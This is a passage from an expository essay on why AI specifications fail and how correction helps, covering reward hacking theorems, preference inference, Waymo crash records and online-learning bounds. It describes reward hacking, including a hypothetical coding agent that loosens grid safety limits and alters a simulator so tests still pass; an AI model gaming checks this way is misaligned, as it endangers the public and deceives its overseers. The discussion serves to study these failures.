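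A preference for simple rules can still go wrong in a structured world. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, a learner must label the sixteen four-digit binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight labels, which are all 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If coin tosses had determined which labels it saw, it would very probably have found the right rule. Developers who have only observed a model while it had no power are in much the same position as the learner that saw only 0s. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish the problems they discuss from test cases that differ from the training data or that an adversary has chosen.

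Learning theory does provide guarantees without assuming that the world is simple, but they are relative to a *model*, which here means a list of candidate rules with a weight for each. Someone has to fix the weights before looking at the data, and the weights must add up to no more than 1. Write P(*h*) for the weight of rule *h* and *n* for the number of examples. If the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

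error on new cases ≤ error on examples + √[(ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

With 1,000 rules of equal weight, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 0.024, so a rule that is wrong on 1% of the examples is wrong on at most 3.4% of new cases. If the list instead contains every possible labelling of a million inputs, equal weighting raises the extra term to about 5.9, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Goldblum and colleagues use the same bound with weights that favour simple rules. A rule with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would then have an extra term of only about 0.06, even though the list still contains every labelling. The sound part of the no-free-lunch theorems is that a model that favours no labelling over any other gives no useful guarantee.

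The bound applies only to the average error. If ambulances make up one visit in a thousand, a rule could turn away every ambulance and still have an average error well below 3.4%.

### Every explanation of what a person does

A program can predict what people will do without identifying what they want. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward function, and argues that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

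They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* measures how much the person values each action in each situation. The *planner* *p* turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy, π = *p*(*R*). The program's task is to infer *R* from π.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* for which *p*(*R*) = π. The one-line proof is to let *p* be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

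Suppose that every evening Ana sets her alarm for six the next morning so that she can go running, and on four mornings out of five she switches it off and goes back to sleep. Most people would conclude that she wants to run but is weak-willed at six in the morning. Three other explanations also fit everything she does. She may be perfectly rational and value setting alarms and then mostly ignoring them. She may value the exact opposite and be perfectly irrational, always choosing the action she values least. Or she may value nothing at all and do everything from habit.

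More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already give the program the whole policy, including what Ana would do in situations that never arise, and all four explanations fit it. In the example with eight sorts of thing at the gate, by contrast, a sixth verdict would have cut the possible completions from eight to four.

This is also why favouring simple rules solves the problem for prediction but not for inferring preferences. When a program predicts labels, a wrong rule will usually make a wrong prediction sooner or later, so the program only has to rely on simplicity until then. But nothing Ana does will ever count against the wrong explanations of her behaviour, so simplicity would be the only basis for choosing between them.

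It tends to choose badly. Take any sensible explanation (*p*, *R*). A short program can work out the policy *p*(*R*) and then attach the label "values nothing, acts from habit" to it. Write *K* for Kolmogorov complexity, *p*_π for the planner that always produces π, and 0 for a reward function that is zero everywhere. Then

*K*(*p*_π, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*,

where *c* is the cost of that extra step and depends on the programming language. The empty explanation is therefore never much more complicated than the sensible one. The same applies to the versions in which Ana is perfectly rational or perfectly irrational.

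The sensible explanation may be much more complicated, because it has to specify exactly how people are irrational. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include such details for every bias. But they only conjecture that sensible explanations are far from the simplest. Their support is informal and includes cultural differences in what counts as rational and the long failure to find a simple recipe.

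They prove that every explanation has a counterpart of similar complexity in which the person has the opposite preferences and acts against them. "Similar" is fairly loose. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand, and the proof doesn't establish which of the two explanations is shorter. Still, a machine's conclusion about whether Ana likes or hates running shouldn't depend on a few bits that come from the choice of programming language.

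The program also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. A common one is that people choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its value. Ana sleeps in four times as often as she runs, so on this assumption sleeping in is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than running. If she is weak-willed, this answer is wrong, and another year of observation would only increase the program's confidence in it.

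The program could instead assume that what people plan calmly the evening before is better evidence of what they want than what they do half asleep. Under that assumption, setting the alarm shows that she wants to run. She could also tell the program that she wants to run. Her statement is also behaviour, so it counts as evidence only if the program assumes that people usually mean what they say, but that assumption is hardly controversial.

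People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share normative assumptions, and they suggest looking for the smallest set that would be enough to infer aims from behaviour. Their result is a serious problem for a program given only behaviour and a preference for simpler explanations, but much less so for developers willing to build in the shared assumptions, although those can be wrong too.

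Evidence from inside a person's head might also help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only an unlikely four of a kind can beat. Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same call. Someone who could read her reasoning could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would first have to know what the different parts of her reasoning stood for, and that takes further assumptions.

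### Every policy

Now suppose people do know what they want, but give the agent a *proxy*, an objective that only approximates it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that are safe in a strong sense, where doing better on the proxy never means doing worse on the true objective.

In their setting there are finitely many states and actions, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward function, and *J*₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. (Later rewards may count for less.) The two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

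*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Two reward functions are *unhackable* on a set of policies if they never rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. An unhackable proxy may still treat two policies as equal when one is really better. Unhackable pairs are of little interest when the two functions are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all the policies identically, or when one of them is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

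Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each room cleaned, while the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot just chooses which rooms to clean, this pair of rewards is unhackable. Any change that raises the proxy score gains at least one point from the attic and bedroom and loses at most one from the kitchen, so the true reward never falls. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true reward is lower.

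The proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's plans are fixed, but hackable if the robot can randomise. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing, and another cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The negative theorem shows more generally that if a set of policies contains an *open set*, then any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on that set of policies are equivalent. For each policy in an open set, the open set also contains every policy with close enough action probabilities. The set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) contains an open set, so the only unhackable pairs on it are equivalent or include a trivial reward function.

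The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum. In the robot's case, the weights are the probabilities of cleaning each room. In general, they are the policy's *visit counts*, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If the robot cleans each room with probability one half, raising the probability for the attic by 0.1 and lowering it for the kitchen by 0.2 raises the proxy score by 0.1 and lowers the true value by 0.1. Whenever two non-trivial reward functions rank policies differently, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other, and an open set of policies contains the changed policy if the change is small enough.

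Skalse and colleagues show that excluding bad or erratic policies does not avoid the problem. The theorem also covers the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best score and the set of almost deterministic policies, because both contain open sets.

The theorem doesn't require the disagreement to be large. Suppose the proxy gives 0.999 points for the kitchen instead of 1. It is still hackable. But the true value of a policy differs from its proxy score only by 0.001 times the probability of cleaning the kitchen, so a change that improves the proxy score can never cost as much as 0.001 points. The robot that gets the highest proxy score cleans all three rooms, which is exactly what its owner wanted. (Other theorems range over proxies and are about how much strong optimisation can lose.)

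Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They add that their definition counts cases that hardly matter, such as a robot that could solve climate change but never discovers this while it learns to wash dishes. They also write that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim about hackability, but the claim about safe optimization also needs evidence about which policies training will find and how much worse those policies are.

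They also prove a positive result that, for any finite set of policies and any true reward function, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward function. For example, if the true reward function ranks policy A above B and B above C, the proxy can rank A first and tie B with C. Their general method for finding such a proxy is to gradually turn the true reward function into its opposite and stop as soon as two policies tie.

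As published, the theorem required only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this isn't enough. If there are only two policies and the true reward prefers one of them, any non-trivial proxy either agrees with it or reverses it, so the two rewards are either equivalent or hackable. The first tie is then between all the policies. The same happens whenever all the visit counts lie on a single line. The corrected theorem excludes that case, and the original proof then works.

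The positive theorem applies to all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. But it shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The proxy that rewarded only the attic was hackable even though the robot had just eight policies to choose from. The theorem's construction also starts from the true reward function, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't write down.

A finite set of policies doesn't give much protection either. Computers store probabilities to a limited number of digits, so strictly speaking every robot has a finite set of policies. One coin was still enough to make the other proxy hackable.

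*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, gives a less demanding definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy people already have. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one.

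Suppose the reference robot cleans each room with probability one half, so its true value is 1.5 points. A robot that gets the best score on the attic-and-bedroom proxy cleans at least those two rooms, so its true value is at least 2 points and the proxy is not hackable in this sense. The attic-only proxy is hackable, because a robot can get the best score on it by cleaning only the attic.

### Small errors about how the world responds

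The agent can be wrong about what its actions will do, as well as about the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models of an environment *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the set of policies contains an open set, any two models that disagree at all about the ranking are exploitable, provided that neither ranks all policies equally. An agent that plans with a slightly wrong model will therefore sometimes put two policies in the wrong order.

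The paper then asks for less and gets a useful guarantee. It ignores pairs of policies unless each model favours a different one by more than some margin ε. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome of a single action. The remaining quantity is the *effective horizon*, which measures how many steps ahead the agent's planning counts. With ε = 1, the value of one perfect step, no such disagreement is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

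1 + 1/√δ.

If the models differ by at most one percentage point, the agent can safely look 11 steps ahead. To look 101 steps ahead, it needs a model accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point, so each tenfold increase in horizon requires roughly a hundredfold increase in accuracy. The bound is tight because some pairs of models break the guarantee beyond it, although a particular pair may do much better.

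## Conceivable, possible and reachable worlds

An agent that plans eleven steps ahead can choose only among futures it can reach in eleven steps. Most of the theorems about labels, preferences and policies cover far more worlds than these, so the table separates four sets of worlds, each contained in the one above it.

| Set | Worlds it contains | Example at the park gate |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | Any that somebody can describe without contradiction | A van arrives before it sets off |
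| Physically possible | Those that the laws of nature allow | A car powered by nuclear fusion arrives |
| Reachable | Those that this system can come to face or bring about from where it starts, with its abilities, in a given time | The truck for the war memorial arrives this summer |
| Likely | Those whose probability is above some stated level | A pram arrives this week |

"Reachable" has a definite meaning only once we specify the system, its starting point and its horizon (the time it has). For example, the fusion car is out of reach for a keeper who retires in the autumn, but it may be within reach of his great-grandchildren.

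The reachable set also grows with ability. A keeper who makes one yes-or-no decision an hour for eight hours has 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences of decisions. Over ten such days he has 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. If he also learns to telephone the police, he has three options each hour, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences in a single day. Many of these sequences lead to nearly the same outcome, but more time and more abilities never make the set smaller.

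The set of likely worlds can shrink even as the set of reachable worlds grows. A rally driver can put a car into far more kinds of skid than a learner can, but probably crashes less in ordinary driving. Greater ability makes more failures reachable, but how likely they are depends on the system's goals. Any safety argument that assumes a system can't do something has to be checked again whenever the system improves.

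### How much a safe objective has to contain

Most of the theorems so far prove that a failure exists somewhere. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead ask how well a very capable agent does on average, and their answer depends on what the agent can reach.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer has preferences over *outcomes*, where an outcome is a whole future course of events. A true reward function *r*\* scores each outcome between −1 and 1. The designer can't write *r*\* down exactly, so the agent gets a proxy *r̂*. The agent then learns exactly how its environment responds and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Both functions score only the outcome, regardless of how it came about, and they call such objectives *consequentialist*. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score the actions themselves,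 such as those used to train a system to imitate people.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for having few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A competent agent can therefore reduce outages by loosening the limits, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The agent's competence makes it dangerous, since an agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted.

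Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best that an agent can do if it knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, and life goes on as before. The *primordial value* is the best that a highly capable agent can do while it pursues an objective unrelated to what anyone wants. They expect this to be much worse, because such an agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary pattern. They put a safety threshold *V*† between the two baselines and call performance below it catastrophic. How bad a catastrophe is, in this technical sense, depends on where the threshold lies.

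The attainability of an outcome *o* is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring it about:

α\*(*o*) = sup over policies π of ρ\*(*o* | π),

where ρ\*(*o* | π) is the probability that policy π leads to *o*. The designer doesn't know the environment, so the theorem uses the average of α\*(*o*) over all the environments the designer considers possible. Write *p* for this average for the most attainable outcome. Write *q* for the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward behind it. If the agent's expected true reward is at least *V*†, then

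I(*r*\*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × D(*V*† ‖ *q*).

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, the number of bits the proxy carries about the designer's wishes. The designer cannot convey a safe proxy in a fixed-length message shorter than this. (Letting the length vary saves very little, about 23 bits in the case worked below.) D(*V*† ‖ *q*) is the KL divergence from a coin that lands heads with probability *V*† to one that lands heads with probability *q*.

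Take *V*† = 0.5, *q* = 0.01 and *p* = one in a million. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits,

and multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. That is the size of a small photograph on a web page. If the designer supplies the information by answering questions of the form "which of these two do you prefer?", each answer carries at most one bit, so it takes at least 2.3 million answers. This would be expensive, but a large company could collect them.

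The result depends heavily on *p*. With the other two numbers unchanged, the bound is:

| Attainability *p* | Minimum information | As a file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4.7 bits | Less than a byte |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits | 290 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 0.3 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

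In the second row the theorem is no obstacle, while the last row would require hundreds of answers from every person alive. The other term matters less, since lowering *q* from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bound only about fourfold. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real system, and Marklund and colleagues are guessing when they suggest that 1/*p* is "perhaps millions or billions" for the coding agent.

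They get a much larger total by adding that a full description of one outcome might take terabytes, so the designer would have to specify millions or billions of terabytes. But the theorem measures the information about the designer's wishes needed to identify a safe outcome, not the length of the outcome's description. By their own calculation, that information grows with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying one takes about seven bits, however many terabytes of logs the outcome contains. For the figure to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be as rare as one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. They may be that rare among random strings of sensor readings, but most such strings are noise that no grid could produce.

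### Why it matters who knows the menu

Low attainability makes the designer's task harder, which seems odd because one might expect fewer ways for things to go wrong when an agent can bring about fewer outcomes.

Suppose Priya sends a friend to fetch lunch from one of a million restaurants, and she doesn't know which. Each restaurant serves a thousand dishes that no other restaurant serves. One dish in a hundred is good, and nothing about a dish indicates whether it is good. Priya writes a ranking of all the dishes, and her friend orders whichever dish on the restaurant's menu she ranked highest.

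Any particular dish has a one-in-a-million chance of being available, so one good dish near the top of her list will almost certainly be unavailable. She needs to have ranked a good dish highly for many of the restaurants. If she wants a good lunch at least half the time, the theorem requires about 2.33 bits for each restaurant, or 2.3 million bits in all. These are the same numbers as in the worked case, and Marklund and colleagues prove a simple version of their theorem in much this way. They compare the list to a contingency plan, because the designer needs to include enough safe outcomes that one will turn out to be attainable.

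If Priya knows which restaurant her friend is going to, she can name a dish in under ten bits. If she also knows that the kitchen has run out of everything except eight dishes, three bits are enough. A short menu makes her task easier if she has seen it, but if she hasn't, it only makes each line of her list less likely to be useful.

Ignorance can also be harmless in the story. If the waiters usually bring something decent to a customer who expresses no preference, a friend who ignores the list does better than one who carefully follows a bad list.

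The theorem assumes that the designer writes the proxy without knowing the environment, that the agent keeps the proxy unchanged, and that the set of attainable outcomes carries no information about what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, instead of keeping a fixed proxy, agents could continue learning what people want while working. Engineers who choose the restrictions know at least part of the set of attainable outcomes before they write the objective, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as stated.

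The assumption about rewards is less realistic. In the theorem, the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing that people hate a blackout on Tuesday doesn't help predict what they think of one on Wednesday. This assumes that people's wishes have no pattern, just as the no-free-lunch theorems reach their pessimistic conclusions by assuming a world without patterns.

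Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but *p* is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that knowing the groups may help very little. If the agent's actions have deterministic results, and the outcomes in a group are always attainable together or not at all, then a group is as attainable as any single outcome in it.

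For lunch, that means a restaurant serves every kind of soup or none. Suppose instead that there are a million soups, all equally good or equally bad, and that each restaurant has a one-in-a-million chance of serving any particular one, independently of the others. Then the chance that a restaurant serves at least one soup is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%,

and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7. Nobody knows where a real agent's outcomes lie between these extremes. There are a great many ways for an electricity grid to run safely for a year, and hardly anyone minds which of them happens. On the other hand, a far more capable agent might bring about outcomes so unfamiliar that people's existing preferences don't sort them into groups at all.

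Even a very large bound would leave some important cases open. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces. But they note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a model with frozen parameters. Such a model doesn't explicitly maximise anything while people use it, although it might behave as if it did. The researchers leave open when frozen models are safe, as a question for future work.

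### Stopping before the best score

A proxy that is dangerous for an all-out optimiser may still be useful to a weaker one. Marklund and colleagues make the agent choose its policy at random, with a penalty for moving away from the best policies available without any information. If *P*₀ is the uniform distribution over those policies, the agent picks the distribution *P* that maximises

λ × (expected proxy score) − D(*P* ‖ *P*₀).

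Here λ is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly the agent searches for a high proxy score. The solution gives each policy a probability proportional to the exponential of λ times its expected proxy score.

Suppose there are a million policies that look equally good in advance. About half have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 1, and about half have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0. One disastrous policy has a true value of −1 but a mistaken proxy score of 2.

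| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the disastrous policy | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 in 26,000 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4.2% | 0.53 |
| 20 | 99.9% | −1.00 |

Weak optimization of a proxy mostly separates good policies from mediocre ones, but as optimization gets stronger, it selects policies that exploit the proxy's mistake. The expected proxy score rises throughout, so the designer gets no warning from it.

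Marklund and colleagues call their general result Goldilocks' Law. If the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, then however few bits the designer conveys, some proxy and some positive λ let the agent do better than the contemporary value. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise, and shows that performance improves as λ first rises from zero. The improvement may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't help anyone find the right λ for an existing proxy. Developers apply this kind of limited pressure when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or when they stop the training early. Both methods also give up some of what a more capable system could have done.

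### Choosing which roads to drive on

Engineers can also limit the worlds in which a system operates. Companies that build self-driving cars specify an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a car is meant to drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. The industry's scale of automation depends on this idea. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a Level 4 car can do all the driving without supervision under certain conditions, while a Level 5 car could do so under all conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4, and no Level 5 cars exist.

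Yao calls self-driving cars "the perfect microcosm of this failure". He argues that they don't obey written traffic laws perfectly, cannot handle unwritten local customs, and fail when something unpredictable happens. He concludes that even with extensive testing and billions in investment, people cannot make these cars safe, because they cannot list all the rules or foresee every interaction.

The record since then looks quite different. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

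| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

That is about three crashes with a serious injury or death instead of 58, and about 180 with any injury instead of just over 1,000. The figures include crashes that were other people's fault. The company did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and outsiders can check the list. The company adjusts the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the "any injury" row, it also raises the human rate to account for crashes that people never report to the police.

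The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, provides an independent check for an earlier period. It reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 64 of these in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure comes from only about 555,000 miles. At the study's overall human rate of about four crashes per million miles, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one more or one fewer would greatly change the result. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the rest of the industry.

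Raw crash counts can mislead. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 219 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 the year before. But the company had put many more cars on the road, and most of the crashes caused no apparent injury. The article also describes three fatal crashes in different states that involved a Waymo car, and the car did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

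Yao could reply that he never disputed the average, and that Waymo's cars do not meet his worst-case standard, but no human driver meets it either. The comparison with human drivers is the one that matters when deciding whether to allow these cars on the streets of Phoenix, and it favours the cars. They achieved that record although nobody has listed every rule of driving, which is hard to reconcile with Yao's claim that safety requires such a list. He himself credits commercial aviation's record partly to "a massive infrastructure of restrictions".

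Both human benchmarks leave out freeways, and experts consulted by the Los Angeles Times warn that the data reflect limited operating conditions. The record is therefore good evidence about city streets like those Waymo already uses, but weak evidence about an icy mountain road. An average is also weak evidence about rare events that could affect every car at once, such as a faulty software update. Establishing a very low death rate takes far more miles than establishing a low injury rate.

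### When a restriction fails

A boundary works only if the system can detect which side of it the world is on. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in Texas slowed and then drove into a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports that on faster roads the software might slow the car for a flooded lane without stopping it, and that Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles.

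Before it had a final remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions that made a flooded, higher-speed road more likely, according to the recall report filed with the American road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). A car may detect flooding only when it reaches the road, so the company has to exclude the weather and places that tend to go with floods. The domain is then a specification too, with failure worlds of its own, such as a burst water main on a dry day.

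Conditions can also change inside a fixed boundary. A recall notice covering 3,871 vehicles describes a second defect, which could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed (NHTSA 2026). The freeway was an approved road, but the software did not handle the construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem. It began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and returning to freeways on 25 June (NHTSA 2026).

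A car can cross the boundary of its approved operating area even when that boundary is in the right place. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that on a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not approved for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car could not continue, so it stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles went round it safely. After more than two minutes, a Honda trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

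When a self-driving car can't interpret its situation, stopping is usually sensible on a quiet street but can cause a crash on a freeway. Designers choose fallback behaviour to suit the system's domain, so a system that leaves its domain may also lose the protection of its fallback.

Software tests also rely on boundaries, and in 2026 AI developers disclosed that some test environments they had believed were closed were not.

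### Limits that nobody chose

Waymo chose where its cars would drive, but much of the data that developers use to train and test AI has gaps that nobody planned. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) uses the term *passive data collection* for taking whatever data a social system produces, such as internet text or users' film ratings. With *active* collection, developers would instead draw test cases at random from the situations they care about.

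Suppose a film service has 1,000 users and 1,000 films, which makes a million user-film pairs, and users have rated 20,000 of them. A program correctly predicts 95% of a held-out sample of those ratings. If we know nothing about the other 980,000 pairs, its accuracy over all million pairs could be anywhere from about 2% to 99.9%. More ratings of the same kind may not help much, because people tend to rate films that are already popular or that the service has recommended.

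Nickel's "possible worlds" are all the ways of filling in the missing pairs that fit both the data and the tester's assumptions. A test is valid if, with high probability over those worlds, its estimate is close to the program's true error. His theorem is that when the data are collected passively from a complex social system and the tester makes only minimal assumptions, no test can be valid for the vast majority of the system, even if it tries to correct for biased samples.

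The mathematical reason is how unevenly people rate things. Nickel assumes that the share of films with more than *k* ratings falls roughly like *k* raised to a negative power, and that the same is true of the share of users who have given more than *k* ratings. If the power were −1, about one film in a hundred would have more than 100 ratings. He adds that collecting more data indiscriminately, or building limited benchmarks for selected areas, is far too inefficient to fill the gaps. The result also covers tests of whether language models can answer factual questions in general, because people write about some facts much more than others.

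Nickel's result is stronger than Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem in one important respect, because the problem remains even in a world where learning from examples works reasonably well. However, when developers can sample at random from the conditions they care about, a large enough test is valid without any further assumptions about the world. A restricted domain makes such sampling much easier, since a company can cover the roads of a few cities far more thoroughly than every road on Earth.

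Nickel's theorem also depends on what the tester wants to know. He counts every pair of user and film equally, so a forgotten documentary paired with someone who would never watch it matters as much as a pair that comes up every day. A company that only wants to know how well its current recommendations are doing needs to assess far fewer pairs, and the ratings it already collects may be a decent sample of them. But if it switches to a program that recommends more obscure films, the new recommendations will include pairs from the unrated 98%, about which the old test gave almost no evidence.

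## What changes when mistakes can be corrected

When a film service starts to recommend obscure films, it has almost no evidence about how good the recommendations will be. A week later it has plenty, because users have watched the films or given up on them. A bad recommendation wastes somebody's evening, but the service can then change the program that made it. *Correction* here means noticing a departure from the intent and then changing the specification or the system. People who can correct mistakes can manage without knowing much about which worlds will arise, as long as no single mistake does too much harm.

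### Twenty mistakes

Suppose the council's wishes about the park come down to twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether prams count as vehicles and whether an ambulance needs its siren on. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, each with its own candidate sign, and exactly one is right. The councillors couldn't write out the twenty questions, but they recognise the right verdict when they hear about a case, and they tell the keeper what it is after each case.

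The keeper can use the *halving algorithm*. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) recounts that Nick Littlestone used this classical method to prove bounds on mistakes in 1988. The keeper lists the candidates that have matched every verdict so far and decides each new case by a majority vote among them. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and he strikes them out. After *m* mistakes, at most 2²⁰⁻ᵐ candidates remain. He never strikes out the right one, so at least one always remains, and *m* can't exceed 20.

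The bound on mistakes holds whichever cases arrive, even if an adversary chooses them. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) describes the setting as a game between a learner and an adversary. An enemy who knows the keeper's method can send him twenty vehicles that he gets wrong, but after that the keeper gets every vehicle right.

The right candidate also only has to be right about the things that come to the gate, not in every conceivable world. A sign whose wording would give an absurd result for a flying saucer is good enough if none comes to the gate. So the bound holds even if the pessimist's first premise is true and every specification fails in some world.

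The bound does not determine the total loss from the mistakes. Using the losses from the earlier table, twenty mistakes about prams add up to a loss of 20, while twenty mistakes about ambulances add up to 20,000.

Doubling the number of candidates raises the maximum number of mistakes by only one. A list of every sign that fits into a thousand bits would allow about a thousand mistakes, which is tolerable if they are all minor, such as mistakes about prams. But no computer could go through that list to count the votes, and shortcuts exist only for some kinds of candidates.

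Halving can also fail when people change how they present themselves in response to the rule. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) proves that it may then keep making mistakes forever. At the gate, suppose each candidate sign admits only vehicles with one colour of badge, and no two signs admit the same colour. Doctors can fetch any badge they need, but everyone else must use the one they have. Only one candidate accepts any given colour, so the majority rejects every badge and no doctor fetches one. A doctor arrives without a badge, the keeper turns her away, and the council tells him he was wrong. If he judges the candidates by the car as it arrived, he strikes them all out, including the right one. If he judges them by what the doctor would have done under each sign, every candidate would have let her in, so he strikes out none and makes the same mistake the next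 day.

### When every candidate is sometimes wrong

Usually every candidate gets some cases wrong, so the keeper can't strike one out after a single error, but he can trust it less. In the *Hedge* algorithm, each of *N* candidates has weight *e*^(−η*m*), where *m* is the number of errors it has made and η is a small positive number. For each case, the keeper picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it.

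His *regret* is the number of errors he expects to make beyond those of the best candidate. To bound it, look at the total weight. It starts at *N*, and it can never fall below the weight of the best candidate, which is *e* raised to −η*L*, where *L* is the number of errors that candidate makes. If the keeper has a probability *q* of erring in some round, that round multiplies the total weight by at most *e* raised to −η*q* + η²/8 (a standard inequality due to Hoeffding). Taking logarithms over *T* rounds gives

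regret ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

A small η makes the keeper slow to learn, and a large one makes him overreact to bad luck. The best choice makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes

regret ≤ √((*T*/2) ln *N*).

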